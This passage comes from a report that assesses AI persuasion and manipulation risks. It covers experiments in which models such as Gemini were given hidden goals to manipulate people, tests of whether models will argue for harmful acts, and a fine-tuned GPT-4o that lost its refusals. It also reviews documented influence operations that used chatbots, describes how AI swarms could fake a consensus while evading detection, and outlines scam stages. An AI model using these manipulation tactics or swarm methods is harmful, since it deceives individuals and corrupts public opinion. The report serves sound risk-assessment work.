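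Finance looks like the most dangerous subject and health the safest, in large part because of the cards the model was compared with. Google DeepMind's own summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), singles out health as the subject where the model was least effective. The finance cards, written as analysts' opinions, hardened the views of only 17% of readers, whereas the health cards, written as reviews from other users, hardened those of 58%. When instructed to manipulate, Gemini hardened more views on health (59%) than on finance (49%).

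Gemini was also poor at selling supplements. When it had only the hidden goal, participants rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5 on health, compared with 4.1 on finance and 4.3 on policy. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training on medical subjects may have made it stiff and repetitive. If so, the low health scores are weak evidence of how a model retrained to remove those habits would perform.

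The three countries differed on every outcome in every subject. Indian participants differed significantly from Britons or Americans in 22 of 24 comparisons, while Britons and Americans differed from each other on five outcomes. Indians were more likely to commit money or sign up for something in the policy and health tasks, even though fewer of them hardened their views. Americans were more likely than Britons to harden their views on policy and to donate.

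These comparisons combine the people who talked to Gemini with those who read the cards. They measure how readily participants in each country changed their minds or spent their bonuses, without isolating Gemini's effect, so they don't show that Gemini manipulates Indians more successfully. They do give a reason not to apply a British result to India.

### Manipulative tactics and successful persuasion

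Akbulut and colleagues also measured propensity, or how often Gemini used manipulative techniques. A second model searched the policy conversations for the team's eight manipulative cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when Gemini was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only a hidden goal.

On policy, explicit instructions to manipulate produced more than three times as many manipulative replies but made no significant difference to any of the four outcomes. Across all three subjects, they produced significantly more change on only three of the twelve outcomes: hardened views on finance, and both belief measures on health. Counting manipulative cues is therefore a poor way to estimate how much a model influences people. A developer who looks for customers asking the model to manipulate people would also miss an operator who simply gives it something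 to sell, and on this evidence that operator would be nearly as effective.

Individual cues had mixed associations with success. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations containing appeals to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs when the model disparaged an out-group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. These associations do not show that appeals to fear make people harder to persuade, because Gemini may have used them with people who were already resisting, and because the researchers did not correct the results for the number of associations they tested.

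The cue counts are uncertain. The judging model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set of mostly borderline ones. Human judges struggled too, and experts agreed with ordinary raters no more than chance would predict. The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is probably too wide for judging errors to explain, but a small difference between two models would not be.

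For a risk assessment, the useful result of these experiments is the difference in effect between talking to the model and reading the cards, for a stated subject and country. This difference was measured directly in people, but measuring it for one model took over ten thousand participants.

### When the target is another model

Recruiting people to test every new model is slow and, for topics such as extremism, unethical, so many researchers use a second model as the target. Liu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested ten models this way in version 1.5 of their risk report (February 2026). In one task, the tested model tried to reverse the attitude of a fixed model playing a voter, and any movement in the intended direction counted as a success. In the other task, the tested model tried to manipulate a vote.

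| Model under test | Attitude reversal: success rate | Vote manipulation: success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.8% | 77.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 97.1% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 95.5% | 87.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 95.3% | 68.0% |
| Grok 4 | 92.2% | 79.2% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 90.7% | 91.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 89.0% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.6% | 65.3% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 82.2% | 94.4% |

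These figures are far higher than any in Google DeepMind's experiments. Liu and colleagues attribute the high scores to models being compliant because developers train them to please users. When the team trained one small target model to resist persuasion, the same eight persuaders moved it 62% less on average.

The training also changed which persuader looked most dangerous. Against the original version of a larger target, Qwen 2.5 32B, Claude Sonnet 4 produced the biggest shift of the eight persuaders and OpenAI's o4-mini ranked sixth. Against the version trained to resist, o4-mini ranked first and Claude Sonnet 4 seventh. If a modest amount of training can change the ranking this much, there is little reason to expect the original ranking to hold for people.

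Replacing human participants with simulated ones can also change how the persuading model behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues did this with Gemini instructed to manipulate, the share of its replies containing a manipulative cue rose from 30.3% to 64.5%. They think this was probably because the simulated participants talked differently from the human ones.

A model's ranking also depends on the task. Doubao Seed 1.8 came last at reversing attitudes and first at manipulating votes. To find out how common such reversals are, Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine published automated tests on the same fifteen models. Seven different models came first on at least one test. Among the eight tests that gave stable results, the average correlation between rankings was 0.25, where 1 means two tests put the models in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. For the five most capable models,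 which regulators care about most, the average was zero.

Part of the disagreement comes from refusals. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five tests of rational persuasion but refused every round of a codeword game like the one xAI used to assess Grok. A refusal scores zero, the same as a failed attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused outright, but when asked to write misleading evidence for a false claim, it corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did as asked, it convinced the target 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% for all the models.

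A low score can mean that a model is bad at manipulation or that it refuses to manipulate. Assessors need to know which, because an attacker may find a way around refusals but would find it harder to supply a missing ability. Developers can tell the two apart more easily than outsiders because they can test a model before its final safety training. Refusals don't explain everything, though, since excluding them raised the average correlation only to 0.34.

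Experiments with people can rank models too. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared how much four models changed people's opinions on immigration and the minimum wage. Claude Sonnet 4 changed them most, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1, which were about equal, and then Grok 4. The order was mostly the same on both issues, so models may well differ consistently in how persuasive they are, at least in ordinary political argument, even if tests on simulated targets are bad at detecting the differences.

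Simulated targets are still useful for screening. A developer can run the same test on each new version and pay for an experiment with people when the score jumps. But nobody should use Gemini 3 Pro's 98.8% in a calculation like the one about vaccines, because that would imply that almost every pensioner who talked to the model refused the injection.

### Whether a model will argue for harm

A model might be very persuasive and still refuse to recruit for a terrorist group. Kowal and colleagues built the Attempt to Persuade Eval to measure whether a model will try to persuade. It has 600 topics, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and acts that almost everyone considers seriously wrong, such as kidnapping for ransom. The tester instructs the model to persuade a user, played by another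 model, who begins with little or no belief in the claim. A judging model then decides whether each message is an attempt to persuade.

The score doesn't depend on whether the simulated user changes its mind, which avoids the problem of simulated users being too easily persuaded. The judge gives only a yes or no because finer ratings were inaccurate. GPT-4o's accuracy at rating how hard a model was trying to persuade fell from 86% on the coarsest scale to 2% on the finest, where it kept choosing the same few numbers. With only two labels, it agreed with human judges 84% of the time.

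Every model in the original test, published in 2025, argued for every harmless claim. On the seriously harmful topics, GPT-4o attempted persuasion in 59 of 100 cases. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about 30, while o3, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku almost always refused. When the researchers instead asked GPT-4o for direct help with the same harmful acts, it refused every time. Its safety training evidently covered requests for help with a crime better than requests to persuade someone to commit one.

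After FAR.AI, which ran the test, told the developers about the results, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and a newer Gemini 2.5 Pro made far fewer attempts, according to FAR.AI's post *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini's rate fell by more than 50 percentage points. But Google lost that progress with Gemini 3 Pro, which complied almost every time in FAR.AI's February 2026 retest. Evidently, each new version of a model needs its own test, even if the previous one did well.

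Models that anyone can download still comply much more often with requests to argue for conspiracy theories. In *Reproducing FAR.AI's study on LLMs*, a student project from early 2026, Mutalib Begmuratov asked four of them to argue for 100 such theories, and they complied 85% to 100% of the time. He also found that small models' safety training worked less well in Uzbek, a language with relatively little training text.

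*LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents PersuSafety, a test that also examines what a model does after it agrees to an unethical task. The researchers gave eight models, all now old, 472 such tasks, including running financial scams and spreading misinformation. Each conversation with a simulated target could last up to 15 turns, and a judging model looked for 15 unethical tactics, including threats and deception.

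Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the tasks and Mistral 7B accepted most of them, but Claude used unethical tactics heavily on the tasks it did accept. The comparison is slightly unfair to Claude because the researchers scored each model only on the tasks it had accepted, and these differed from model to model. Still, a refusal rate doesn't measure how a model will behave on the tasks it accepts. When the models could see a target's weaknesses, they also adapted their tactics to them, even when the goal was harmless.

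Two studies from 2026 disagree about whether some models are generally more manipulative than others. *CogManip* (2026) scored 13 models on 1,000 scenarios and gave the worst marks to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek v3.2. It suggests that the risk may grow with general ability, although GPT-5.4, one of the most capable models it tested, was not in the worst group. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six leading models on six kinds of task, from negotiation to office work, and found that the rankings barely correlated from one task to another (0.055 on average). *CogManip*'s ranking may therefore not apply to other sets of scenarios.

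In a risk assessment, willingness tests belong with the safeguards because they help estimate how many harmful conversations a developer's service would block. That protection can be weak. When Kowal and colleagues retrained GPT-4o through OpenAI's own customisation service, its refusal rate on seriously harmful topics fell from 9–39%, depending on the type of harm, to 2% or less.

### Months of contact, real stakes and determined adversaries

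All of these tests are short. Participants in Gemini's test used it only once. PersuSafety stops at 15 turns because later messages became repetitive, and in the Attempt to Persuade Eval, models made fewer attempts as conversations drifted over ten turns. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026), an experiment with 120 people, looked at how long effects lasted and found that people recovered most slowly from appeals to authority, a tactic missing from Google DeepMind's list of eight. The study leaves longer-term interaction to future work. A companion app can talk to someone every evening for a year, and no published score measures whether its influence builds up or wears off over that time.

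The stakes are small too, for good ethical reasons. Gemini's participants could lose a few dollars at most, and they had no history with the invented funds and supplements. The results could overstate how easily people are manipulated, because people may give in more easily when little depends on it, and those in the policy task could not leave the browser window to check what they had heard. The results could also understate it, because someone in debt or in love might be much easier to manipulate than a study volunteer. Google DeepMind is looking for ethical ways to test deeply held personal beliefs, according to King, and plans to add audio, video and agents that can act for the user.

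The tests also don't include an adversary who learns. The retrained GPT-4o comes closest, but the researchers removed its refusals without making it better at persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues excluded highly personalised techniques aimed at vulnerable people, and did not study models as tools for writing propaganda. They assigned people to conditions at random and reported how the whole group responded. A fraudster who contacted a hundred people could ignore the ninety who didn't respond and spend a month on the other ten, using whichever model refused least and whatever approach had worked on the last victim.

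## The case for putting covert political influence first

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway a public while hiding who is behind it. States already run such operations, with staff, budgets and superiors who expect results. OpenAI alone has exposed 30 covert operations by states and others in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The stakes are also unusually high, since a government controls an army, a budget and much of the law, and very few voters can decide a close election. In 2000, a margin of 537 votes in Florida decided the US presidency.

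Covert political influence is much older than language models, so the case for putting it first depends on what AI adds. The best-known answer is *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), which *Science* published in 2026. Its 22 authors include computer scientists, psychologists and the journalist Maria Ressa. They worry more about software that can pass for a crowd than about software that can write a brilliant argument.

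### How a swarm would fake a consensus

Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep persistent identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content, and adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond. Under this definition, the agents also need little human oversight and can operate on several platforms at once. Older networks of automated accounts mostly repeat the same material on a schedule. Platforms catch them because independent people rarely post the same things at the same moments. A swarm whose members write differently and post at different times would not show that pattern.

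Suppose a government wants a neighbouring country to cancel a package of military aid. Its swarm of AI agents first maps who talks to whom online and picks out a farmers' group, a veterans' forum and a network of parents. It places a few personas in each, and for months they chat about tractors, pensions and school buses. Then the farmer persona complains that the aid money could have paid for cheaper diesel, the veteran persona brings up a hospital that closed, and the mother persona asks why her son's class has 34 children. The personas like one another's posts. When one version of the complaint attracts more replies than the others, the swarm adopts it within minutes. A real person who belongs to two of these groups hears that the aid money should be spent at home from people who seem to have nothing else in common.

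None of these posts has to be very persuasive, because the reader is responding to the number of people who seem to agree. Imagine that one reader gives a 10% chance to the claim that her government is hiding the true cost of the aid. A comment from a stranger is weak evidence. Say that a stranger is 1.2 times as likely to make it if the claim is true as if it is false. One such comment should raise her estimate to about 12%. Twenty comments from people who had each reached the conclusion independently would multiply the odds by

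1.2²⁰ ≈ 38

and her estimate would rise to about 81%. If a single operator wrote all twenty, and would have written them whether or not the claim was true, they are worth nothing as evidence and she should stay at 10%.

Real people don't multiply odds in their heads, and twenty comments would change few people's minds that much. But Schroeder and colleagues hold that people adjust their opinions more to what their peers seem to think than to evidence. They also point out that the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency of many pooled guesses to beat an expert's, depends on the guesses being independent. A swarm destroys that independence while its accounts still appear to be separate people.

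Developers' tests could miss this threat because they examine one model in one conversation. A swarm of fake accounts could succeed with a model that is no more than ordinarily persuasive, and a request to write a farmer's complaint about diesel gives the model almost no reason to refuse. Each post might even be accurate, since the deception is about who is speaking and how many people they represent.

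Some of the harms on the paper's list don't require changing public opinion. Thousands of personas could harass a judge or a reporter, adjusting the abuse to each reply, until the target withdraws from public life. An operator might even welcome exposure, because people who learn that much of what they read is fake may also stop trusting what is genuine.

Schroeder and colleagues make these claims conditional on how platforms rank posts and how much they profit from fake engagement. Schroeder returned to the subject in October 2026 with a mostly different group. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are conducting influence operations at scale. They expect mixed teams to come first, with people supplying strategy, local knowledge and accounts, and models supplying translation, volume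 and variations on a message.

### What operators have done with chatbots so far

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI described two such mixed operations in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*. It named the Russian one Dark Clark. Dark Clark's operators targeted several Latin American countries, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there, although some of the work seemed aimed at domestic politics in Argentina and Bolivia. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, so the operators connected through VPNs, services that disguise a user's location.

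According to Bot Mutiny, the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them making campaign material with its models. They did make some, however. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) mentions fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and says that some of the stories spread far enough for fact-checkers and officials to rebut them.

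The operators also seem to have controlled the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India. They ran it under the invented name Mia Clark and hired local researchers on salary, as Lautman (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*. The center published more than 60 articles, many of them original research. OpenAI believes the researchers worked in good faith and did not know who employed them.

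The most successful episode began in May 2026, when the operators, by their own account, posed as an education authority in Lima and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a nationalist leader whom some Ukrainians admire and many Poles hate because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school held such an event, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). A Polish news report followed, and then a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland.

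OpenAI grades operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far material travels from where operators first posted it. OpenAI described Category 2 in an earlier case as posting on several platforms without a significant audience on any of them. The higher categories cover material that reaches established media, then public figures, and finally material that leads to a policy change or other concrete action. Dark Clark received a 5 because a politician responded, and it is the first operation at that level that OpenAI has disrupted.

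That grade records the furthest point that any part of the operation reached, so one politician's remark can raise the whole campaign's grade. It doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. OpenAI also warned that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. A bigger problem for the argument about AI is that the operation that spread furthest got its best result from a forged email and an old grievance between two countries, neither of which required a language model.

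The Iranian operation, which OpenAI called Bogus Bylines, relied on the model more heavily. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the US-Iran conflict and draft pitches to editors. Antoniuk reports that about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers. NPR, citing NBC News, reports that the UK-based Middle East Monitor ran at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists.

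The same operators also had ChatGPT write batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the comments Category 2. The group used the same model for both, but the articles did better because editors gave them an audience. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the model's language helped the articles pass as authentic, and that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago. The model gave the operators real but modest help. OpenAI judged that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

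Other cases look similar. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, which OpenAI published in August 2026, describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel. Lautman says the institute published copied research and put researchers' names on articles they hadn't written. Two months earlier, OpenAI had banned two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that it described in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*. The Record reported on Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. Its operators asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for what looked like an election interference team in Africa. The plan combined online work with local networks and large events, and its most ambitious project had a budget of up to $600,000 a year.

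Anthropic's cases cover a wider range of tasks. The company's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including influence operations, and names state propaganda institutions among the actors. According to DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), Iranian state propagandists used Claude to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral and to write a doctrine for influence campaigns. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of Russia's state media, used Claude to produce articles. Neither case involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models. The company warns that it chose its cases because they were notable and new, so they don't represent typical misuse.

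The closest documented case to a swarm is an earlier campaign that also ran on Claude. Software Plaza's *Claude AI exploited in global influence campaign using 100+ fake political personas* reports that the operators kept a structured file on each persona, tracking its past activity and changing political views, and that Claude kept the characters consistent across platforms and languages. When someone accused a persona of being a bot, it often answered with a joke. The campaign had at least four separate parts, and Anthropic's researchers thought its patient approach might be harder to detect than an attempt to go viral. The campaign had the memory and persistent identities included in the definition of a swarm, but it did not demonstrate autonomy at scale.

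Autonomous AI has come into use sooner in cyber operations than in political influence operations. Most of the cyber operations in Anthropic's report used AI to carry out or direct the attack, often with several agents working together. One Russian espionage group had agents check whether security products detected its malware, then rewrite the malware and check again until nothing caught it. Schroeder and colleagues describe the same feedback loop for political messages, which agents would test on an audience and rewrite until people responded. The analogy isn't perfect, because a virus scanner gives a clear result in seconds, whereas replies and likes are a poor guide to what people believe. Still, an operator who wanted to build a swarm in late 2026 would not have to invent the technology.

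### Planted claims in chatbots' answers

An operation can also get its material into AI assistants' answers. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. The social network analysis company Graphika and other researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that had made a similar false accusation against the politician Tim Walz in the previous election cycle.

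By the next morning, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and the AI Overview on Google's search page were repeating the false accusation. NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, found this by asking several AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The AI Overview cited sources that didn't mention the matter. Google and Microsoft had announced safeguards for the midterm elections the month before.

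Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council's analysis and previously directed the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, thinks the chatbots gave the claim "the authority of an answer rather than a post". That seems right. Hardly anyone asks a chatbot about an accusation they have never heard of, so the people most likely to type NewsGuard's question had already seen the video or heard about it, and wanted to know whether to believe it. The chatbots would then have spread the claim to few new people, but made those who were checking it much more likely to believe it.

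The size of this effect is much less certain. AI Overviews have billions of monthly users, but NewsGuard's test doesn't show how many of them asked about Talarico or how long the wrong answers lasted. Brandt's analysis, published on 2 November, the day before the vote, shows that a foreign group got a false claim into major AI products during an American election, but not that the claim changed votes. The view count doesn't show this either, since it includes people who laughed at the video and people who live outside Texas.

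Brandt thinks Storm-1516 could have benefited from a data void without targeting chatbots. A data void is a subject on which reliable information doesn't yet exist. For the first hours after someone invents an accusation, the only pages that discuss it may be the ones spreading it. Search engines had the same problem in the previous decade, when they returned Kremlin propaganda on subjects that few authoritative sources had covered.

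Other operators seem to be writing for machines. Schroeder and colleagues cite the Pravda network, a pro-Kremlin operation that copies articles across hundreds of web domains. The sites are awkward to use and few people visit them, which suggests that the articles are meant to be collected by programs that gather text for language models. The paper calls this "LLM grooming". A model later trained on web text could learn the invented stories.

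Training is slow, however, and the Talarico answers appeared within a day. They probably came from tools that look up current web pages while replying. The two routes need different remedies. A developer can correct a bad lookup within hours by changing which sites the tool uses, or by having it warn the user that information is limited. A falsehood absorbed in training is harder to find and remove, but it must also compete with everything else written on the subject, so planting one is easiest where little has been written. Neither route requires the operator to have access to Google's or Microsoft's systems, unlike a bias built in by an assistant's owner.

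### The objection that few people are listening

Sceptics can point to many failed operations. The best-known one before generative AI was the 2016 Twitter campaign by Russia's Internet Research Agency. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that 1% of users saw 70% of its content and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Posts from a later Russian operation, Doppelganger, typically had about a thousand shares on X but no likes or replies, which suggested to OpenAI that the shares were fake. One post did receive three replies, all calling it a fake.

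Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps with volume and translation but not with the main problem of getting material in front of people in a way that seems credible. Bogus Bylines supports his point, since no one with an audience promoted the comments. Among the 30 operations OpenAI documented, those that reached real media outlets also tended to spread further than those that depended on fake accounts.

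In the title of her essay, DiResta separates three things an operation might achieve: production, persuasion and power. She accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but says it remains an open question whether they influence public opinion. The sceptics' evidence is mostly about the gap between producing content and persuading people. It is less relevant to power, because an operation can affect what a government or party does without persuading much of the public.

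In the Peruvian case, a few schools and one news report were enough to prompt a proposal from a member of the European Parliament, even though the number of Poles who changed their view of Ukraine may well have been close to zero. Harassment works on an even smaller audience. If a swarm drives one electoral commissioner to resign, it changes who runs the election by influencing only that person.

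Officials can also misjudge the public. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues examine this danger in Africa, where an estimated 36% of people used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide, and where radio was still the most widely used source of news in a survey of 38 countries. A swarm there would miss most of the population but would reach many of the journalists, civil servants, politicians and religious leaders who set the national agenda. They might mistake a manufactured online consensus for public opinion. Radio presenters might then repeat the swarm's claims, with no sign of where they came from, to listeners who have never been online.

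This is a good answer to the complaint about small audiences, but it weakens another part of the case. The more an operation depends on forged emails, salaried researchers, street events and sympathetic politicians, the less of the resulting harm is due to a language model. Dark Clark's operators could have done nearly all of the same things in 2016 if they had written more of the text themselves. Anyone who puts this pathway first because it can change who holds power still has to show that AI makes such changes more likely. The swarm is the main candidate for doing that, but so far it is a forecast based on parts that work separately.

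The poor results of known operations are also weaker evidence than they seem, because OpenAI and Anthropic can report only the operators they catch. These include careless ones, such as a group that asked ChatGPT to write its memos to head office. A more disciplined group could run a downloaded model on its own machines and never appear in a threat report. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite experiments in which small downloadable models on ordinary hardware cut the time and cost of writing short political posts in a persona's voice, though nobody has tested their use in a real coordinated campaign. The cost of persuading each voter is a separate question that depends on how many people an operator can reach.

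### Who can interrupt an operation

The company that provides the model can see an operation's plans, sometimes before anything is published. Dark Clark's reports to its superiors gave OpenAI something close to the operation's files, including the name of the center and the story of the schools. Linvill told NPR that using AI as a shortcut had helped get the Russians caught. But a provider sees only what people ask the model for. To learn what happened next, OpenAI had to look for matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, because the operators' claims of success were unreliable.

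Banning accounts also doesn't end an operation. OpenAI wrote about a Russian campaign called Stop News in October 2024, and a year later *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) described OpenAI again banning accounts linked to it. By then the operators were also trying to make videos with other companies' tools. A provider that sees only some of a group's prompts may not recognise the group. Lautman cites an investigation which found that Politology, a Russian influence network, had paid for both ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI found possible links between Politology and Dark Clark but could not say whether the same organisation was behind both.

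Social media platforms can see accounts, when they post and how they interact, which is the evidence most likely to reveal a swarm. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look for suspicious coordination continuously and submit to public audits. They prefer this to judging whether posts are true, because it spares platforms from deciding political arguments. They concede that attackers will learn to imitate real grassroots movements, which can also look coordinated when thousands of people get angry at once. Platforms also have a financial reason to act slowly, since fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that attract advertising. And they cannot see messages sent outside their services, such as emails.

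Governments can follow money and people in ways that companies can't. In 2024 American prosecutors charged two employees of RT, a Russian state broadcaster, over covert payments to a US company that worked with prominent right-leaning influencers. Scanning for fake accounts would not have found that scheme, because the influencers were real. But a government may be running the operation itself. Schroeder and colleagues say domestic politicians are often among the most prolific sources of misleading information, and Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues describe how Ethiopia's government organises online influence to support its own narratives. Even a well-meant rule requiring users to prove who they are would, besides hindering a swarm, expose dissidents who can speak safely only if they are anonymous.

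Editors had the best chance of stopping Bogus Bylines, since every article had to get past one of them or through an open submissions page. A video call with each new contributor would have made the seven invented journalists much harder to pass off as real, although small outlets that have little money and need free copy have reasons not to insist on one. Reporters and fact-checkers can also fill a data void, which gives chatbots something accurate to find, but that takes time and staff. It also takes courage in Mali and Ethiopia, where pressure on fact-checkers can steer them away from sensitive political claims.

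Google and Microsoft can also act when their tools are about to repeat a planted claim. Brandt wants chatbots to tell users when information on a subject is limited or poorly sourced, as many search engines do. This would have given a voter unsure about the Talarico video an honest answer on the second day, though it would not have stopped the video from spreading on X.

To combine these partial views, Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, charities and international bodies that would collect evidence and publish verified reports of incidents. In the Bogus Bylines operation, OpenAI had the prompts, a dozen outlets had the pitches, and Facebook could have seen how many people opened the articles. An observatory with all this evidence could have estimated how many readers the operation reached, and perhaps warned the remaining editors before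 the hundredth article appeared.

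## The case for putting fraud and recruitment of individuals first

People who lose money to fraud usually notice, and many report it, so fraud leaves much better records than covert political influence. In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints and recorded losses of nearly $21 billion. About $17.7 billion of that came from online fraud, according to *FBI releases annual internet crime complaint report*. People aged 60 and over reported losing $7.7 billion, about 60% more than in 2024 according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans.

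A fraudster also needs to persuade very few people. Suppose a gang approaches 1,000 people and three of them hand over $40,000 each. The gang takes $120,000 and loses only time on the other 997. If a network of fake accounts changed three minds in a thousand about a policy, support would rise by 0.3 percentage points, which is too small for most opinion polls to detect. It would probably also be too small to detect in an experiment with a few hundred people in each group. A model that raised the gang's success rate from one in a thousand to three in a thousand would triple the gang's income and could still look harmless in a developer's test.

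### How much of the loss involves AI

In its 2025 figures, the FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time. It recorded 22,364 of them, with losses of nearly $893 million, or about 4% of all losses, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The share was higher for investment scams, where the FBI linked AI to $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost, or about 7%, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

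The average complaint involving AI involved a loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. The gap may reflect the type of scam rather than the use of AI, because investment scams account for 71% of the AI-linked losses and take large sums from each victim with or without AI.

The FBI thinks its AI figures may be too low. A woman who exchanged messages with a language model for two months may still believe she was talking to an engineer in Singapore, so she would have no reason to mention AI in her complaint. But the figures also cover much more than language models. The uses the FBI describes include voice clones and forged identity documents, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). A scammer can deceive someone with a cloned voice without using a language model. The $893 million could therefore be too high or too low as an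 estimate of fraud in which a language model helped persuade the victim.

People who have worked inside the scams give more direct evidence. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 of them between 2022 and 2025, along with five victims. Most of the insiders were trafficking survivors whom crime syndicates had forced to work in guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said that ChatGPT was part of their daily work. Workers used it to translate messages, make their drafts sound like a wealthy professional's, and suggest replies to victims' messages they pasted in.

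So syndicates certainly use language models. But interviews with 34 people, whom the researchers found largely through charities and survivor networks, can't show how common this is across the industry or how much more money it makes the syndicates. For nearly all of the remaining $20 billion in the FBI's figures, AI use is only presumed.

### The stages of a long scam

Gressel and colleagues studied romance-baiting, a scam in which someone builds a friendship or romance over weeks of messages and then steers the victim into a fake investment. Its four stages are contact, trust, request and extraction.

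At the contact stage, workers message large numbers of strangers and drop those who have little money or keep raising doubts. Over the following weeks, they try to become part of the victim's daily routine and gradually mention their own success as investors. At the request stage, they invite the victim to invest on a platform the syndicate controls, where the first small gains look real and the victim can often withdraw them. During extraction, the syndicate presses for larger sums and invents fees and account problems when the victim tries to take money out. Losses often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

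A model could do most of this work, measured in hours. In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% handled only the contact and trust stages, which are text conversations that follow a playbook. The syndicates give the later stages to senior staff because a clumsy request can waste weeks of preparation. Gressel and colleagues expect humans to keep handling those later stages for some time.

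By 2025 some syndicates were using models to vary their opening messages, and a few were testing whether a model could help one worker run several conversations at once. None of the insiders described fully automating the stage where scammers build a victim's trust. The main obstacle was cost, since trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying a developer for access to a model. Gressel and colleagues think falling prices and police raids on the compounds will change that, which is plausible but still a forecast.

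### Trials of models against people

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could manage the trust stage. They told 22 volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a trained member of the university's staff. The other was software, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that kept a memory of earlier days' conversations and delayed its replies so that it seemed to be typing. Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks but kept the conversations platonic. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

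About ten volunteers (46%) did what the model asked, while about four (18%) did what the person asked. The volunteers also reported trusting the model more (p = 0.007) and sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages. One described the model's persona as "almost addictive". Another asked the persona whether he was using AI to reply, and accepted his explanation that he was typing between work projects.

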